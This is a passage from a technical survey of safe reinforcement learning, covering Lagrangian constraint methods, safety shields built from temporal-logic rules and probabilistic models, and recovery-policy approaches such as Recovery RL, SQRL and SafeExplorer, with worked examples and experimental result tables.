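Their remedy has two parts. They add a penalty proportional to the square of the excess, which takes effect at once while the multiplier is still catching up. They also stop adjusting the network's parameters directly by gradient ascent, because a given change in the parameters can alter the prices by unpredictable amounts. Instead they calculate a target price for each state,

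λ_target(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

where F(x) measures how far the policy breaks the constraint when it starts from state x and ρ is the weight of the penalty, and they train the network to reproduce these targets. They prove that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions, and they report better safety and higher returns than existing methods, with steadier training.

A better controller still learns about danger from the costs the agent incurs. Ray and colleagues argued in 2019 that standard algorithms with neither a model of the environment nor a store of past experience must keep having unsafe events to learn from them. They considered methods with either one more promising for reducing harm during training.

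## Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A shield checks the agent's actions against a model of the environment and stops unsafe ones before they take effect. Unlike Lagrangian methods and CPO, a shield can block the first dangerous action the agent tries, if someone has modelled the danger beforehand. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from research on reactive systems, which are hardware and software that respond continuously to inputs.

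### From a safety rule to a shield

The designer first writes the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The symbol G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step". Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the inlet valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The rule for the water level is

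G(level > 0) and G(level < 100)

and the rule for closing the valve is

G(if open and X close, then XX close and XXX close)

In words, whenever the valve closes, it stays closed for two more steps. A matching rule covers opening. The method handles only safety properties, rules whose violation can always be detected after a finite number of steps. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety property, because no finite delay proves the drone will never arrive.

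The designer also supplies an abstraction, a coarse model of what the environment can do. For the tank, it tracks the level in whole litres and describes how it can change in one second. It leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent learns about by trial and error. The abstraction needs no probabilities, but it must include every possible change in what it tracks.

A program then turns the rule and the abstraction into a game between two players. One player picks the actions, and the other picks what the environment does next from the options the abstraction allows. The program finds every state from which the first player can stay safe forever, whatever the opponent does. These states form the winning region, and the shield allows an action only if all its possible results are in that region. The tank game has 602 states. Its shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above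 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could add 6 litres and the model treats any level above 99 as unsafe. It also forbids closing the valve when the level is below 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could take the level below 1.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the example of a drone flying among buildings to explain the calculation. In a simplified version, the grid has columns 1 to 5 from west to east and rows A to C from south to north. A building fills cells 5A and 5B. The drone can fly one cell north or one cell east, but the wind may carry it diagonally northeast instead. It can land safely anywhere in row C.

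The program works backwards from the building. It marks 5A and 5B as unsafe, then marks any cell where every available action could lead to a marked cell. Cell 4A qualifies, because flying north could end in 5B and flying east always hits the building. No other cell qualifies on the next pass, so the search stops.

| Cell | North may lead to | East may lead to | Shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2A | 2B, 3B | 3A, 3B | north, east |
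| 3A | 3B, 4B | 4A, 4B | north |
| 4A | 4B, 5B | 5A, 5B | nothing |
| 4B | 4C, 5C | 5B, 5C | north |

The shield stops the drone flying east from 3A. That move cannot itself cause a crash, but it could put the drone in 4A with no safe action left.

### Before or after the agent's choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an action only if it is unsafe. Pre-shielding is simple to add to algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions, as some versions of PPO do. Post-shielding works with almost any agent, including one that has finished training and has no information about the shield.

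When the shield replaces an action, the reward could be credited to either the agent's choice or the substitute. Suppose the drone in 3A picks east, the post-shield substitutes north, and the flight earns a reward. If the algorithm credits that reward to east, the agent may keep choosing east. Alshiekh and colleagues consider this harmless while the shield is active, since choosing east in 3A then has the same effect as choosing north. The algorithm can instead penalise each blocked choice, which discourages unsafe choices but does not guarantee that the final policy avoids them. In both cases the shield has to remain in place after training. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. The algorithm can then update its estimates for several actions in a single step.

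Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield blocks no more than it has to. In at least one environment consistent with the abstraction, each blocked action would create a chance of a violation, whatever the agent did afterwards. Learning algorithms that converge on ordinary Markov decision processes also converge with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process. This argument requires that the shield's behaviour stay fixed and that the agent observe any memory the shield uses, such as how long the valve has been open.

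### Early experiments and the limits of the model

The experiments tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured areas in a set order without hitting walls. In one of them, it also had to avoid another moving robot. The grid, car and tank shields each took two seconds or less to compute. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. Shielding also sped up learning in the water tank task but made no difference to the score in Seaquest.

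The way the shield gave feedback affected the results. In the grid world with the moving robot, only the agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the best route. In the other grid world, an agent trained with a large penalty for violations but no shield never reached the top reward.

The models in these experiments were unusually good. The grid-world shields used exact descriptions of the environment. The Seaquest shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen supply and number of rescued divers directly from the game simulator, while the agent had only the screen images.

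The guarantee can fail with a less accurate model. When solving the game, the program counts any behaviour that the abstraction rules out as a win for the shield. Otherwise the opponent could break the model's rules at will, and often no action would count as safe. The proof therefore shows only that no violation can happen until the environment departs from the abstraction. For example, if a faulty valve let in 3 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the tank. Similarly, if a gust could carry the drone two columns east, flying north from 3A could end in the building.

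Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but they argue that it is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state. The review adds that, even with a perfect model of the physics, a shield that can keep a system out of every state marked "collision" cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

### The cost in computation and learning

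The backward search takes time proportional to the size of the model, but the model grows very quickly as the designer adds detail. One drone on a grid of 21 by 15 cells has 315 positions, two drones have about 99,000 combinations, and three have about 31 million. Computer scientists call this state explosion. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more. Designers can shrink the model by leaving out features that do not affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination.

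A shield can speed up or slow down learning. In one of the review's demonstrations, a drone had to deliver a package while the shield treated a second drone as an opponent trying to hit the first. Over five training runs, the shielded agent had no collisions and reached a similar reward to the unshielded agent in a fraction of the time. The hard part of the task was avoiding the other drone, which the shield handled. In other tasks a shield can slow learning, because some experience of unsafe states may help an agent to generalise. A restrictive shield can also keep the agent away from the best solutions.

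In a second demonstration, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone the long way around a building and lowered its final reward. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than the unshielded drone. With these shields, the drone learned faster and received more reward than with no shield or the zero-risk shield, but it had more violations than with the zero-risk shield.

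### Why a limit on each decision is not enough

A shield that tolerates some risk needs a model with probabilities. For each state s, a program calculates V(s), the lowest probability of failure that any policy could achieve from there, often over a fixed number of steps. V is 1 in an unsafe state. The risk of an action is the average of V over its possible results:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′)

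where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Suppose the wind diverts the drone on 10% of its moves. In 4A, flying north hits the building 10% of the time and flying east always does, so V(4A) = 0.1. Flying east from 3A leads to 4A with probability 0.9 and otherwise to 4B, which has a safe way out. Its risk is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and a shield with a limit of 10% allows it.

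In 2020, Jansen and colleagues introduced a probabilistic shield with a relative limit. It blocks an action whose risk exceeds the lowest achievable risk by more than a set factor (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*). If some action has no risk, the shield blocks every risky action whatever the factor, as an absolute shield would, because any multiple of zero is zero.

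Neither kind of limit controls the total risk. Suppose the drone comes to 100 narrow gaps in a row. At each one it can fly through with a 1% chance of crashing or take a safe detour. A limit of 1% per decision allows it to fly through every time, and the probability of at least one crash is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The calculation at each gap assumes that the drone will behave as safely as possible afterward, but nothing forces it to. Lowering the limit is a poor remedy, because keeping the total risk at 1% over 100 risky decisions would require a limit of about 0.01% per decision. That limit would block every gap, even for a drone that needed to fly through only one.

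The review acknowledges the problem but still favours limits on single decisions, because methods that count earlier risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they restrict the agent for risks it has already survived.

### Carrying the remaining risk allowance

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the remaining risk allowance part of the state. The agent starts with an allowance equal to the permitted probability of failure. Whenever it acts, it also chooses an allowance q(s′) for each state that might come next. If its current allowance is q, these choices must satisfy

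Σ P(s, a, s′) q(s′) ≤ q and q(s′) ≥ V(s′)

The first condition keeps the average allowance from growing. The second ensures that the agent can meet its allowance from whichever state it reaches. Since V is 1 in an unsafe state, a crash always uses an allowance of 1. The agent may also randomise between actions, and the first condition then applies to the average over them.

Suppose the drone reaches the row of gaps with an allowance of 5%. Flying through the first gap uses 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, which leaves 0.04 to spread over the 99% of cases where it survives. Its new allowance is 0.04/0.99, or about 4.04%. After five gaps the allowance is down to about 0.1%, too little for another 1% risk, so the drone has to take nearly all the remaining detours. Its total chance of crashing in the five gaps is 1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%.

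The agent can also divide its allowance unevenly. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of causing a crash and a 48% chance each of leading left or right. With an allowance of 10%, the agent can give 6.25% to each side. If the right side has a route with no risk, the agent can instead give 12.5% to the left and nothing to the right. The total is 10% in both cases.

The team proved that any policy that chooses actions from the current state and allowance keeps total risk within the limit, during training and afterwards. With the exact V, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all safe policies. In practice the program uses an upper estimate of V, because the usual method of calculation approaches V from below and would understate the risk. Using this estimate can lower the reward, but the loss disappears as the estimate improves, provided that some policy keeps total risk strictly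 below the limit.

The proof requires a finite environment in which the designer knows every probability that affects safety. The team calls this a strong assumption but notes that most shielding methods make it. The agent also has more to learn, because it must choose allowances as well as actions.

The researchers trained PPO with this shield in six simulated environments and compared it with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and ordinary PPO. The environments had 81 to about 100,000 states, and the limits on the probability of failure ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The shielded agent stayed safe throughout training. In the four grid tasks with a maximum reward of 1, it reached or nearly reached that maximum. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian appeared to learn the constraint, but neither learned to earn a good reward in any environment.

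The comparison favours the shield, which had the safety probabilities in advance, while the other methods had to learn about danger from experience. Training was also short, at 25,000 to 500,000 steps. Spoor and colleagues trained their Lagrangian agents for 35 million steps, though on different and more complex tasks. The experiments show how useful a correct model can be, but not what CPO or PPO-Lagrangian could achieve with longer training.

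### No shield can be both safe and fully permissive

In the original setting, where the agent must never fail, a shield can make every policy safe while leaving every policy that was already safe unchanged. In May 2026, Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can guarantee both when the permitted probability of failure is strictly between 0 and 1.

Their counterexample has five states. A robot starts at a junction and is randomly sent left or right with equal probability. On each side, it can choose a safe action or one that always leads to failure. The permitted probability of failure is 50%. A policy that takes the bad action on either side alone fails half the time, which is within the limit, but a policy that takes it on both sides always fails.

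Suppose the robot has gone left and picks the bad action. If the shield blocks this action, it interferes with the first policy, which was safe. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the bad action on the right, or the third policy would always fail. But blocking the action on the right interferes with the second policy, which was also safe. This happens because the probability of failure depends on what the robot would do on both sides, while the shield receives information only about the side the robot reached.

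This is consistent with the results for shields with a risk allowance. With those shields, the agent divides its allowance between left and right before chance decides the direction, and this division gives the shield the missing information. A shield as Heck and colleagues define it receives only the history so far and the agent's current choice.

The team offers several shields with weaker guarantees. An optimistic shield assumes the safest possible behaviour on every path the agent did not take, so it never interferes with a safe policy. At the junction, however, it allows the bad action on both sides. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour on the other paths, which keeps every policy safe but blocks the bad action on both sides at the junction.

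A saturated shield lies between the two. It is safe, but allowing any additional policy would make it unsafe. At the junction, one such shield allows the bad action only on the left and another allows it only on the right. Neither is better, so the designer has to choose. The team proved that saturated shields always exist but has no general method for computing one in full.

The team's programs approach a saturated shield step by step, starting with one that allows only the safest actions. They consider choices from the agent's past behaviour one at a time and allow each only if the whole shield remains safe. The offline version uses a log of earlier behaviour, and the online version updates the shield between episodes. It cannot update during an episode, because this could let an unsafe policy through even if each version of the shield were safe.

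The table shows results for agents trained to maximise reward without regard to safety. Each cell gives the probability of failure, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The per-decision shield in the table allows an action only if its risk is within a fixed difference, rather than a fixed factor, of the lowest achievable risk.

| Task | Failure limit | Absolute shield | Per-decision shield | Online shield |
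|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 20% | 0%, 2.0% | 12.5%, 73.5% | 12.5%, 93.6% |
| Power management | 5% | 0%, 77.1% | 47.9%, 100% | 4.7%, 83.9% |
| Drone delivery | 20% | 0%, 20.7% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 53.8% |
| Larger drone delivery | 20% | 0%, 16.0% | 13.9%, 91.5% | 19.7%, 73.3% |

In the power-management task, where the agent serves requests on a limited battery, the per-decision shield blocked nothing and the agent failed almost ten times as often as permitted. In the larger drone task, this shield stayed within the limit and allowed more actions than the online shield, but it did not guarantee this result. The new shields did not always help. In the smaller drone task, with an agent that chose actions at random, they allowed almost exactly the same share of actions as the absolute shield.

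Computing time was not a serious obstacle in these tasks, the largest of which had about 87,000 states. The online shield handled between 700 and 1,800 decisions per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the absolute shield. The constructed shields needed less than 500 megabytes of extra memory. All these methods assume that the designer knows the environment's probabilities exactly.

### Learning a set of possible models

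In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption. Their program tries each action in each state many times in a simulator and calculates a range for every transition probability. It then builds the shield for the worst combination of probabilities within those ranges. The agent still has a risk allowance, but its choices must now stay within it for every combination of probabilities in the ranges.

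The less data there is, the more cautious the shield must be. Suppose the drone flies through a gap 100 times without crashing. The team's statistical method then gives a 95% interval for the probability of a crash that runs from 0 to about 3.6%. After 10,000 flights without a crash, the upper end is about 0.04%. A model with 1,000 uncertain transitions needs wider intervals, because the 95% confidence must apply to all of them at once. The upper end then rises to about 10% for 100 flights and 0.11% for 10,000.

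If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, every policy that follows the shield meets the limit on total risk, so the guarantee has the same confidence level as the ranges, which was 95% in the experiments. The guarantee also requires a finite model of everything relevant to safety. Samples alone cannot rule out an event that has never occurred, so the designer must know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for any possible transition. The method also needs data on dangerous actions, from a simulator or earlier operation. Collecting these data on a real machine could cause the accidents that the shield is meant to prevent.

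The team tested two versions of each of three tasks (media streaming, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game), using 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair. When samples were few, a shield built from simple estimates of the probabilities often broke the safety requirement, although its agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met the requirement whenever the program could build them. With few samples, they were overly cautious, and in a slippery version of Pacman the ranges were too wide for any shield to exist. As the number of samples increased, their agents' rewards approached those earned with a shield built from the true probabilities.

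Each safety evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to detect rare failures reliably. The team averaged its results over training and over three random seeds, which helps, but the main evidence that the robust shields are safe is the proof.

### Gaussian-process models with a backup policy

Robots and vehicles have continuous positions and speeds, so a program cannot list all their states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses Gaussian processes to learn how such a system moves. These are statistical models that give a range of uncertainty with each prediction, and the range usually widens where data are scarce.

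The shield also needs a backup policy, in this work a simple linear controller, and a region in which that controller can keep the system safe forever. Before each action, the program predicts what would happen if the agent took the action and the backup policy then took over for a fixed number of steps. It represents the uncertainty at each step as an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that should contain the true state with high probability. The agent may act only if every ellipsoid stays within the safety limits and the last one lies entirely inside the backup region. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over immediately.

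The designer sets a limit on the total risk and divides it among the steps. With a tolerance of 0.01% per step, the risk over an episode of 1,000 steps is at most 1,000 × 0.01% = 10%, and it may be lower.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The designer must supply the backup policy and its region, and the system must start inside that region. The system must respond smoothly to changes in state and action, and disturbances must be limited. The models' ranges of uncertainty must be reliable, and the true distribution of future states must be close to the bell-shaped one that the program uses. The designer must know enough about the system to find a reliable backup policy, but does not need a full model of it. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the team derived that policy from the simulator's dynamics.

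The experiments covered ten tasks with five training runs each. At the end of training, the shielded agent had no violations in any task. The table compares it with two methods that limit expected cost, and lists the average reward followed by the share of safe episodes.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart that balances a pole at a target speed | 30.7, 100% | 152.0, 98.0% | 171.0, 81.1% |
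| Car climbing a hill | 91.3, 100% | −30.4, 99.5% | 73.2, 88.4% |
| Navigation around an obstacle | 22.9, 100% | 15.3, 93.9% | 34.2, 0% |
| Hopper | 1,000, 100% | 1,005, 97.6% | 624, 0% |

In the cart task, the shielded agent was perfectly safe, but CPO earned about five times as much reward with 98% of episodes safe. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had no backup policy, so they started with less information than the shielded agent. The figures leave out the beginning of training, when the Gaussian-process models were still inaccurate and the shielded agent had some violations.

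In Hopper, the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The backup policy kept the robot upright for all 1,000 steps and collected the full reward for staying healthy, but the robot never hopped forward as intended. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute such limits to the quality of the backup policy and the small size of the region where they can prove it safe. They suggest that more complex systems may need learned backup policies.

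## Recovery RL: learning from recorded failures when to take over

Recovery RL learns its own backup policy and a rule for when that policy should take control. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) keeps the explicit constraint of a CMDP. The constraint function is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the discounted probability of a future violation must stay below a threshold. The agent starts with offline data that contain violations, rather than the model of the environment that a shield needs. The data don't have to show anyone completing the task.

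### Training the safety critic

The agent has two policies. The task policy pursues reward and takes no account of safety, while the recovery policy tries only to avoid violations. Which of them acts depends on a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the risk Q of taking action a in state s. A Bellman equation defines this risk in terms of the risk one step later:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ_risk E[Q(s′, a′)]

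Here c is 1 if s is a violation and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the agent would take there. The factor 1 − c is there because an episode ends at a violation. For each recorded step, the training program calculates the right-hand side using a slowly updated copy of the critic and moves the critic's estimate towards it. A recorded collision therefore raises the estimate for the step just before it, and later the estimates for earlier steps.

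Recovery RL sets γ_risk below 1, so distant violations count for less and Q is not simply the probability of a violation. In one navigation task, γ_risk was 0.8 and the risk threshold was 0.3. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps then has a risk of 0.8^5 ≈ 0.33, which triggers a takeover, but one that is six steps away has a risk of 0.26, which does not. In a maze task, where γ_risk was 0.5 and the threshold was 0.15, the takeover comes only two steps before a certain collision. The threshold therefore partly determines how early the takeover happens, and a threshold of 0.3 does not mean that the agent accepts a 30% chance of a violation.

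### One decision

Suppose the delivery robot uses the values 0.8 and 0.3, and its task policy proposes driving straight on past a shelf. Half the time the robot would drift close to the shelf, where the critic's estimate for its next action is 0.8. Otherwise it would stay clear, with an estimate of 0.1. The robot is not touching anything now, so c = 0 and

Q = 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.36

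The estimate is above 0.3, so the recovery policy takes over and steers the robot away. At 0.3 or less, the robot would have driven straight on.

The robot then stores the step twice. The copy for the critic and the recovery policy records that the robot actually steered away and hit nothing. The copy for the task policy lists "straight on" as the action, with the reward and new position that steering away produced. Without this relabelling, the task policy would never learn what happens when it proposes going straight on, and might keep proposing it. Both policies and the critic keep learning from new experience throughout training.

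The model-free version of the recovery policy is a network trained to pick the action with the lowest estimated risk. The model-based version learns from the recordings how the environment responds to actions, then searches for a sequence of 5 to 15 actions with the lowest total risk.

### Six simulated tasks and a surgical robot

The team recorded violations by placing the agent at random points and driving it at the nearest obstacle. In the block tasks, they used a simple controller to move a gripper towards a red block, and added random noise to its movements near the block so that the gripper was likely to topple something.

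| Task | Offline transitions | Transitions with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1, around obstacles | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2, around obstacles | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Maze seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Lifting a block without toppling any | 20,000 | 363 |
| The same, with a moving arm in the way | 20,000 | 896 |
| Surgical robot avoiding obstacles | 6,000 | 649 |

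The simulated experiments used six baselines, all built on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses past experience and encourages varied actions. Lagrangian relaxation penalizes the policy by an adjustable weight λ times the amount by which the critic's estimate exceeds the threshold. Reward-constrained policy optimization (RCPO) subtracts λ times the critic's estimate from the reward. Risk-sensitive policy optimization starts with a high λ and lowers it to zero. SQRL combines Lagrangian relaxation with a filter that rejects risky actions. The last two baselines were an agent with a fixed penalty for violations and one that ignored violations.

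The four baselines that use a critic received the same offline data as Recovery RL and pretrained the critic on them in the same way. The fixed-penalty and unconstrained agents received neither the data nor the pretraining. For the four, the experiment is a fair test of whether to use a critic to penalize risky actions or to trigger a takeover, though Recovery RL had two advantages. It also trained its recovery policy on the offline data, and the team tuned γ_risk and the threshold for Recovery RL first, then mostly reused those values for the baselines. The team then tuned λ for Lagrangian relaxation and RCPO, and based the λ values for SQRL and risk-sensitive policy optimization on the best one for Lagrangian relaxation.

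The main score was the number of successes during training divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each. Over ten runs per simulated task, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next-best method. The baselines tended to complete the tasks about as often, but with many more violations. In the block-lifting task, model-based recovery had the most successes and the fewest violations. With the moving arm, Recovery RL completed the task less often than the best baseline but was safer. The model-free version did much worse than the model-based one in both block tasks, perhaps because planning ahead makes up for some of the critic's errors.

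This kind of ratio can mislead. An agent with 9 successes and no violations scores 10, while one with 899 successes and 99 violations scores 9. The score also excludes violations in the offline data. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that people can stage these violations under supervision, and they found that 1,000 transitions worked well for block lifting, compared with the 20,000 used in the main experiment. If the smaller set had the same share of violations, it contained only about 18.

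The physical experiment used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot whose cables make its movements imprecise. Guided by an overhead camera, the robot had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next-best method, and it generally had more successes and fewer violations than both Lagrangian relaxation and the unconstrained agent. The ranking was the same in a second task with an invisible forbidden zone. Each method had only three runs on the obstacle task, and the team did not try RCPO on the real robot.

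In further tests on block lifting, performance fell sharply without pretraining on the offline data. Freezing the critic and the recovery policy after pretraining did much less harm. Without relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

### Missed and needless takeovers

An error in the critic changes the agent's behaviour only if it moves an estimate across the threshold. If the critic had estimated the risk of driving past the shelf at 0.25 instead of 0.36, the task policy would have kept control and might have hit the shelf. If it estimated the risk of entering a harmless doorway at 0.35, the recovery policy would turn the robot back every time, so the robot could never learn a route through the doorway.

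Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened.

| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 72% | 58% |
| Block lifting | 95% | 98% |
| Block lifting with a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

A high share of violations under the recovery policy suggests that it took over too late or performed poorly. A low share suggests that the critic failed to detect the danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues find a high share encouraging, because an agent that recognises danger could call a human supervisor. That would help only if the warning came early enough for the person to act. It would not have helped with the surgical robot, where every violation happened under the task policy.

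*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes late takeovers in a pole-balancing task, where all the mistakes happened after the safety policy had taken control. Results also depended heavily on how that policy was pretrained. One pretrained policy led to no mistakes in three runs, while the worst led to more than 25.

Recovery RL can take over needlessly even when its critic is accurate. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) point out in *RECREG* that the critic estimates risk under the current mixture of task and recovery policies. Suppose that after some action, a skilled recovery policy would avoid a collision 98% of the time, but the current mixture would soon crash 40% of the time. Recovery RL can then block the action because the mixture's estimated risk is high, even though the agent could have taken it safely.

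Goodall and Belardinelli's method estimates an action's risk by assuming that the backup policy takes over immediately afterwards. This permits more actions, but it ignores the risks that the task policy will take later, so the risk limits for single steps must add up to no more than the total limit. Goodall and Belardinelli consider dividing the total equally between steps too cautious in practice and carry the unused allowance forward instead. They prove that the total risk stays within the limit if the risk checks are correct and the backup policy is safe enough from every starting state. In small environments where a table can list every state, their method nearly always reached the required probability of safety, and did so more reliably than Recovery RL, CPO and the Lagrangian methods.

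A designer can also make the critic pessimistic, as Recovery RL does by training two critics and using the higher estimate of risk. Pessimism causes more false alarms. With external disturbances on flat terrain, the critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) classified about 7% of safe episodes as unsafe, compared with under 2% for a competing fall predictor. The paper argues that this error is preferable when the stakes are high. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) found that its critic still made the opposite error, classifying a non-negligible share of unsafe actions as safe.

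### SQRL: filtering actions without a recovery policy

Recovery RL took its critic from SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (*Learning to be Safe*, 2020) trained the critic on an easier task where failures were tolerable, then used it while the agent learned a harder one. At each step, the agent samples several actions from its policy, discards those whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold and picks from the rest. If none remain, it takes the least risky one. A Lagrange multiplier also pushes the policy towards actions below the threshold.

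A simulated four-legged robot trained with SQRL had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second. It fell in about 5% of episodes while learning to walk at 0.4, and an agent without the critic fell about three times as often. In another task, a simulated hand had to turn a cube further than in pretraining. SQRL dropped the cube least often, but the agent without the critic performed the task better. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to SQRL being too cautious.

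The Recovery RL paper also proves that the method is safe, but under assumptions that the experiments did not impose. The critic must be exact, the pretraining data must cover every state and action in the new task, and a safe action must always exist. Finally, any step that can lead to failure must do so with a probability above the threshold. With a threshold of 5%, for example, no step could have a 1% chance of leading to a fall.

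In the Recovery RL experiments, SQRL's critic learned from the recorded violations rather than from an easier task. The results therefore compare filtering with recovery but don't measure how well a critic transfers between tasks.

### Uncertain estimates and shorter predictions

A critic's estimate can be badly wrong out of distribution and show no sign of it. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a critic that also estimates how well its data support each prediction. The recovery policy takes over when the risk or the uncertainty is too high. They trained this policy on 150 to 200 recordings per task of a person steering the robot out of trouble, and gave the same policy to a baseline with an ordinary critic. The table lists unsafe events during training, then the final success rate.

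| Method | Removing a block from a stack | Moving a nut onto a peg | Inserting a USB plug (real robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 270, 67% | 450, 52% | 56, 71% |
| Penalty for violations | 281, 71% | 410, 55% | 37, 70% |
| Recovery, ordinary critic | 220, 75% | 358, 61% | 35, 68% |
| Recovery, risk or uncertainty | 154, 81% | 310, 67% | 15, 83% |

On the real robot, recovery with an ordinary critic was hardly safer than a penalty. Safety improved greatly only with the uncertainty estimate. When the team added distracting objects and moved the cables, the critic with this estimate still detected only 57% of unsafe USB trajectories, compared with 51% for the ordinary critic. It correctly passed 91% of safe trajectories, compared with 65% for the ordinary critic.

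*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei et al., 2026) replaces the long-range estimate with a learned model that simulates the next few steps and predicts violations in them. In four simulated pushing and ball-kicking tasks, this led to 12% to 48% fewer failed episodes than a Recovery RL-style critic, although the smallest difference was well within the variation between runs. The paper also compares its method with PPO-Lagrangian and CPO starting from the same pretrained policy, but only on reward, so it does not show which approach was safer.

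### A less favourable comparison with Lagrangian methods

Relabelling suits SAC, which can learn from actions its current policy did not choose. PPO assumes that the policy being updated produced the data, so relabelled recovery steps distort its updates. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by leaving recovery steps out of the policy update and imitating recoveries only when they succeeded. The paper compared this method with a PPO version of Recovery RL and with two constraint-based methods. The table gives the average number of falls during training over ten runs.

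| Method | HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | Ant (four-legged) | Go1 (robot dog) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without protection | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| PPO version of Recovery RL | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

The constraint-based methods had far fewer falls than the PPO version of Recovery RL in two of the three simulated tasks. This does not overturn the 2020 results, because the PPO version has no safety critic. Instead, it switches to a pretrained recovery policy whenever the robot strays a set distance from an upright pose. In Ant, that policy was unreliable, and the agent kept returning to states from which it could not recover.

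The Recovery RL score omits the falls needed to train the recovery policy. When Daneshmand and colleagues counted these too, SafeExplorer's reduction in falls compared with ordinary PPO shrank from 255-fold to 21-fold for HalfCheetah, from 43-fold to 2-fold for Ant and from 21-fold to 2.8-fold for Go1. Reusing the same recovery policy for several tasks would spread these training falls across them.

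Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, object to safety critics because these critics need examples of unsafe behaviour. They instead keep the new policy close to a varied but safe policy, which a designer can build from an existing controller or from recordings without violations. The agent then has no examples of danger to learn from, and its safety depends on how closely it stays to the safe policy.

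## SAFER: skills trained on safe and unsafe examples

Skill priors also keep a new policy close to recorded behaviour. Researchers first built them to speed up learning and mentioned safety only as a possible later use. *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) was an attempt to use them for safety. The method learns from recordings of both safe and unsafe actions and trains the prior to make the unsafe ones unlikely.

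### SPiRL: a prior over sequences of actions

Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020) introduced SPiRL in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*. SPiRL trains three neural networks (an encoder, a decoder and a skill prior) together on recordings that need no rewards or task labels. The encoder compresses a short sequence of actions into a skill z, a list of ten numbers, and the prior learns to predict z from the state in which the sequence began. For example, if the gripper holds a kettle, the prior should treat lifting as likely and sweeping as unlikely.

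On a new task, the robot carries out each decoded sequence to the end before the high-level policy picks again. The decoder does not receive the state, so the robot cannot react to a person who steps in front of it halfway through a skill. For each skill, the policy's objective counts

r̃ − α KL(π(z|s) ‖ p(z|s))

where r̃ is the reward collected during the skill, p(z|s) is the prior, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the prior. The training program raises α when the divergence exceeds a target δ and lowers it otherwise. This makes α a Lagrange multiplier, but it puts a price on departing from recorded behaviour. Costs do not enter the formula at all.

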